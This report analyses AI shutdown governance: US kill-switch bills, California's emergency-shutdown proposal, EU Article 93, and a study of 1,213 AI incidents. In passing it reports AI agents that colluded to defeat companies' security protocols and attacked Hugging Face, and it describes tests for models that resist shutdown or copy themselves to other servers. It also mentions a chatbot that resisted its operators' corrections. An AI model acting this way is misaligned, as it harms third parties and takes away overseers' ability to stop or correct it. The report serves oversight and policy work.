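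Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI later suspended deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Pausing training is much easier to order than withdrawing a public model because it doesn't cut off customers.

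More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies also called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez notes that proposals like this concern how fast companies develop new systems. They do not specify who should stop a system already running.

### Kill-switch bills in Congress

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes three bills in Congress on halting AI systems. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, dates from late July and has support from both parties. It would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. Throttling is useful because a developer could slow a model down, or limit each customer's use of it, while hospitals and businesses kept some service.

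The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have NIST develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill called the AI Emergency Button Act. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a separate bill with the same name on 24 September.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. For the furniture company, "shut off the AI" could mean blocking one agent's bank password or withdrawing a model from every customer worldwide. A bill has to distinguish between these actions because justifying them requires different evidence.

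Federal action may take a long time. ITPro expects it could be months before the president signs anything, and San Jose Inside's *Newsom Changes Mind on AI, Orders CA Agencies to Develop Safety Plans* reports that Donald Trump called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

### California's plan for emergency shutdowns

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has changed his mind about kill switches. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that he worried about stifling innovation and objected that the bill exempted smaller models that could be dangerous.

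On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom of California ordered state officials to work with outside experts on stronger rules. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom promoted the report on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

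The developer would have the first responsibility to contain a dangerous model. State officials would step in if it refused to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the other conditions:

- officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control;
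- they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat;
- the order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily;
- officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed;
- the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

Based on what the government disclosed, the directive against Fable 5 would probably have failed this test, because a known bypass with no demonstrated harm isn't compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. California law defines catastrophic risk partly by the danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the attack apparently fell far short of those thresholds. But hundreds of agents attacking an outside company during a test might well count as a serious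 risk of losing control.

The plan would require developers to work with cloud providers on procedures for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Independent technical bodies would regularly test these procedures and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires no such tests. The article describes models already running on independent outside servers as hard to disable, and a complete shutdown as a last resort.

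Good tests need independent testers. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". The report suggests that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, so that developers no longer choose and hire their own. This would remove some of the pressure, although auditors might still hope for jobs at the companies they inspect.

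Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe were imminent. According to San Jose Inside, current law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so a developer might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The shorter deadline would have limited value in such a case if it ran only from when the developer recognised the agents as its own, which took OpenAI four days.

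The report also recommends that the state be able to limit the use of AI in designing more powerful AI, and that developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research. It deals only with catastrophic risk, so the proposed shutdown power would not cover a welfare model whose errors led to false accusations against thousands of people.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on it when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can't halt an attack in progress, but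 the threat of damages may persuade developers to build reliable ways to shut their agents down.

### What the European Commission can do

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

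The Commission may start with a structured dialogue and make the provider's commitments binding. This process is better suited to a risk that builds up over months than to agents that are already attacking a company, and the article sets no emergency timetable. Withdrawing a model from the EU market, though, mostly means blocking users by location, which is easier than sorting them by nationality.

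| | US directive of June 2026 | California's recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | Commerce Department | State officials, if the developer fails to act | European Commission |
| Evidence | A demonstrated bypass, with no published security finding | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate"; risk-reduction measures need an evaluation |
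| Review | No published procedure | A court, after the order takes effect | Optional dialogue first, and the EU courts |
| Testing the stop | None announced | Regular independent tests | The Commission can evaluate the model, but no shutdown drill is compulsory |
| Return to service | In stages, after a new classifier | When the imminent danger has passed | No specific conditions |

California's proposal is the most complete of the three, but its condition for returning a model to service needs improvement. An imminent danger can pass just because the model is off. If officials then had to lift the order without evidence that the developer had fixed the fault, the danger could return. Anthropic took a better approach in the Fable 5 episode, changing the safeguards before it restored worldwide access.

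### Abuse and dependent services

A government that can switch off a model could misuse that power, for example to punish a company whose politics it dislikes or to help a competitor. Nobody has shown that the Commerce Department acted in bad faith over the June directive, but outsiders could not rule it out because the department published neither the directive nor its evidence.

Supporters of a shutdown law can draw the opposite conclusion from the same episode. The government halted two models without a law designed for the purpose, so refusing to pass one doesn't prevent abuse. A statute could at least require evidence, a limited order and a hearing. This is a good argument if the new law replaces improvised powers instead of adding to them. If the federal government could still use export controls, it would have little reason to choose the stricter procedure.

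Court review after the order is also limited, because customers may have moved to another developer by the time a judge rules. In California's follow-up investigation, a state office would be examining an emergency order from its own government. An outside reviewer would be more convincing, especially if the order turned out to be a mistake.

Other critics worry about everyone who relies on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly withdrawing a model could disrupt businesses overnight and cause economic harm, particularly if officials used the power too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, pointed out that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point doubted that a switch could reach every AI system, because someone would first have to locate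 those running on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres.

Their replies to these concerns are mostly practical. Guccione thinks a kill switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself but would set a minimum standard for developers and let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of a vendor's promises. Barlet expects clear rules to encourage companies to adopt AI, because uncertainty puts them off more than regulation does. All three work for companies that sell security products, so they have some interest in customers preparing for emergencies.

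Many customers seem unprepared to stop their AI agents. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% it had forecast. These organisations couldn't be sure of stopping their own agents, whatever powers governments had over AI developers.

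Guccione advises companies to list the AI models they use and the work that depends on each, and Barlet suggests having alternatives from other providers. A second provider would have helped during the withdrawal of Fable 5, which affected only Anthropic's models. It would help less if officials halted several models over a weakness they all shared. The furniture company would then need an employee who still knew how to pay the suppliers by hand.

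## Evidence from 1,213 incidents and forty governance instruments

The cases so far are unusual because each left behind an official report, a lawsuit or published data. They can't show how often people stop a harmful AI system, or what usually prevents them. To find out, Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied the AI Incident Database. The resulting preprint, revised in October 2026, also surveys forty laws, standards and company policies.

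The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database, which has collected public reports since 2020. An entry needs only an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, so entries range from fatal car crashes to deepfakes.

### How the study worked

Perez started with 1,480 entries and set 80 aside to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately classified the other 1,400. For each incident they read the database's summary and up to eight news reports, and answered three questions:

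1. Was the AI system central to the harm? (It wasn't in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.)
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could anyone have stopped it, and if no means of stopping it was in place, was the missing element technology or legal authority?

Perez fixed these questions before the models began, but decided how to resolve their disagreements only after both had finished and he had looked at the disagreements in 200 incidents. This protects less against bias than fixing everything at the start. However, if nothing else resolved a disagreement, the study used the answer less favourable to his argument.

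### Who stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from:

- companies and other private organisations (76);
- government agencies (58);
- courts (41);
- platforms and infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies (34);
- technical cutoffs built into the system (32).

Only 13% of the stops were kill switches in the usual sense. In more typical cases, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX also counts as a stop.

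The 80% figure depends on what counts as a stop. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count. The "no stop" group therefore includes a case in which a shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one hitting a small child. But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian does count. The harm was over before the withdrawal in both cases, so it isn't obvious why the study treats them differently.

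### What was missing

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. Perez attributes 506 of these gaps to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology.

The study classified no incident as impossible to stop, but it defined "possible" broadly enough to include stops that required technology nobody had built yet. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry because its cameras couldn't distinguish the lorry from a bright sky. The study classified a stop as possible because better detection could have been developed.

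Perez's main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial disparities, but no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did hear a challenge but let judges keep using the scores, with some cautions. One could equally argue that the court had the authority to stop their use and chose not to.

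The models' answers often differed on whether a stop was available or only possible when a company could switch off its own system but no law required it to. This happened in 273 of the 972 incidents.

### Why physical harm is different

Legal gaps are in the majority overall, but not for physical harm or for agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision.

| | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap |
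|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **Type of system** | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

The likely explanation is how quickly the harm happens. A deepfake can stay online for months, and the platform can already delete it but lacks a duty to do so. A car can hit someone within a second or two of going wrong, which is too fast for a court order to prevent, so the car itself has to detect the danger.

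This explanation fits vehicles and robots, but they account for only 24 of the 51 technical gaps in the physical group. Another 18 involve chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. It is debatable whether these cases lacked technology or a legal requirement. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that didn't pass, would have required companion chatbots to stop replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. If all 18 chatbot cases were legal gaps, the split for physical harm would be 31 legal to 33 technical, and the reversal would almost disappear.

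The reversal for agentic systems is better supported, but it mostly concerns vehicles and robots. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots and only 6 involve software agents. Six cases provide little evidence about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which happened after Perez's data ended in May 2026. Perez didn't plan either breakdown in advance, so both need confirmation on new data.

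Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Licensing may also contribute, since a regulator can suspend a driverless car's permit. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

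### How well the findings hold up

The most serious problem is that the database records failures. If a safety controller halts a warehouse robot before it touches anyone, there is usually no news story and no entry. If built-in cutoffs activated 1,000 times a year and prevented all harm in 990 of those cases, the database might contain at most a handful of the successes but many of the 10 failures. A court order is much more likely to appear because it usually comes after the harm. The database does accept near harms, but it doesn't label them consistently, so nobody can count them.

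The data indicate that once an AI system has caused a harm that reaches the news, an institution is much more likely than a built-in cutoff to stop it. Perez concludes from the low number of built-in cutoffs that technical means were rarely decisive, but the data can't support that as a general claim about AI.

"No stop" can also mean that nobody reported one. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) searched the same database for official responses from the organisations allegedly responsible and found them for only 48 incidents. This is an undercount, because editors started tagging responses only in 2023, but it suggests that the record often lacks the organisation's account of what it did next. A model reading at most eight reports could easily miss a quiet withdrawal six months later.

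Other research finds that strong responses are uncommon. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found changes to the design or development of AI in 112 incidents, about 11% of those it examined, and AI companies initiated 109 of them. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by deployed language-model applications, reports that over 10% ended in a complete shutdown. That is roughly compatible with Perez's 20%, which covers more kinds of system and includes partial stops. But a higher stop rate isn't necessarily better. *RealHarm* treats the shutdowns as a sign of poor preparation, because a company with a good incident plan might have had a milder option.

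The coding is more reliable on what stopped the system than on whether a stop was feasible. The two models agreed on the first question in 80% of incidents and on the second in 60%. Chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement on feasibility, judging by Perez's chance-corrected score of 0.32. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, he changed the coding of five.

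These errors probably don't affect the 80% figure much. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share without a stop was 83%. Resolving the contested cases the other way raises the overall figure to 86%. The split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable, partly because Perez has no measure of how often the models agreed on it.

It also depends on a convention in the instructions, under which the models had to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez reasoned that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content, enforceable across borders. But according to the same instructions, platforms can't reliably screen such content before it appears, which is a technical limit. The table shows how the legal share changes under different assumptions. The last two rows are calculated from Perez's counts.

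| Treatment of the 632 gaps | Legal | Total | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 506 | 632 | 80% |
| Only gaps on which both models agreed | 388 | 469 | 83% |
| 78 disagreements that the convention settled, recoded as technical | 428 | 632 | 68% |
| 249 cases where both models cited the convention, left out | 257 | 383 | 67% |
| The same 249 cases, recoded as technical | 257 | 632 | 41% |

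The last row is an extreme assumption, because a removal duty clearly would help with many deepfakes. But it shows that the convention could determine which kind of gap makes up the majority. It is safest to conclude only that authority is often missing for harms that unfold slowly, and not to rely on the exact 80% figure.

Repeating the study on the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor might reveal more near misses, because that database separates events that caused harm from those that plausibly could have. However, it processes news in four-day windows, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so later articles can turn one incident into several entries. For example, a crash in March and the resulting suspension in May might appear as separate events.

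### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez's survey covers AI laws from the US, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, along with international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible.

| Law | What triggers a stop | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly a risk to health, safety or rights, or non-compliance | Overseers, deployers, providers and regulators |
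| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | The company, at the request of any central government agency |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The company, on a minister's order |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | A serious incident | Developers and providers, or a state agency |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation | The provider or regulators |
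| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The provider or regulators |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A customer disables the labelling of AI-generated content | The provider revokes the licence, and the customer must stop using the system |

Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others provide for cutting off a service or a customer's use of it, which can leave the underlying model running elsewhere.

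Even the EU gives only private parties the power to press a stop button. A national authority can instead order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, within 15 working days at most. Since "recall" includes disabling a system already in use, the authority can stop a system this way, but slowly. Korea's emergency shutdown is faster in principle. Any central agency can request it, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for it.

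Many of the laws also leave the regulated company to judge whether it has to act. Under the EU Act, a deployer monitors a system according to the provider's instructions. The duties can move to a company less able to carry them out. If a firm substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, it becomes the provider, although the original developer may still run the model. The original developer must then help the new provider comply, but the Act doesn't specifically require help with an emergency stop.

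None of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The emergency-stop standard for machinery and the EU's trading rules at least require a person to re-enable the system, but neither is in the survey. Perez excluded laws that regulate an existing activity into which AI has been introduced, such as vehicle codes. His finding therefore covers only AI-specific law and understates governments' power to stop AI. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission used ordinary consumer-protection powers to make the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent, though the agency had to rely on the company's sworn statement that the models were gone.

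The count of forty is also a little misleading because it includes thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the chatbot to end a conversation. Counting them as one entry would leave 28 instruments, seven of them binding laws.

### What Perez would add

Perez proposes letting an agency order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt dangerous AI activity. The agency would give reasons for each order and set conditions for restarting. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. The expiry would limit abuse but, like California's proposal, could let a system restart before the developer had fixed the fault.

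Perez also proposes a delay before certain actions become irreversible. A bank could hold an AI agent's transfers for an hour, so that staff who stopped the agent could also cancel its last payments. This is probably his most practical idea, because it still helps when staff stop the agent late. The delay would suit supplier invoices better than emergency medical orders, and he allows exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

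For AI that controls physical equipment, he would require a manual control that anyone nearby could use without a password. Remote stop commands would need authentication. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum level of service while their AI was off. A hospital, for example, would need enough staff to triage patients.

### Scoring laws on override and shutdown

Perez mostly records whether a binding stop exists and what it reaches. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a way to grade the quality of such provisions. They assess all of a country's official AI policies together, on 25 criteria, and give one of the scores for "override and deactivation mechanisms":

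- 1 if the policies don't mention them;
- 2 if they mention them without clear definitions;
- 3 if they define them for some critical situations, but not fully for both override and shutdown, or not in an easily accessible form;
- 4 if they clearly define both for most critical situations;
- 5 if they define robust, accessible and well-documented mechanisms for all relevant situations.

Legal force gets a separate score. The EU and Korean AI acts would each receive a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2, even if Singapore's guidance were more detailed. Perez's survey, by contrast, groups a detailed voluntary framework with a law that doesn't mention stopping.

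Prabhakar and colleagues haven't yet scored any country on override and deactivation. Because the scale combines the two, a country with an excellent shutdown law but no right to override individual decisions could get the same score of 3 as a country with a strong override right but no shutdown law. The scale also doesn't cover return to service or whether anyone has tested the mechanisms.

Override and deactivation also make up only 1% of a country's overall score under the default weights. A country that went from no mention of stopping AI to the best possible provisions would raise its total by 0.04 points on the five-point scale.
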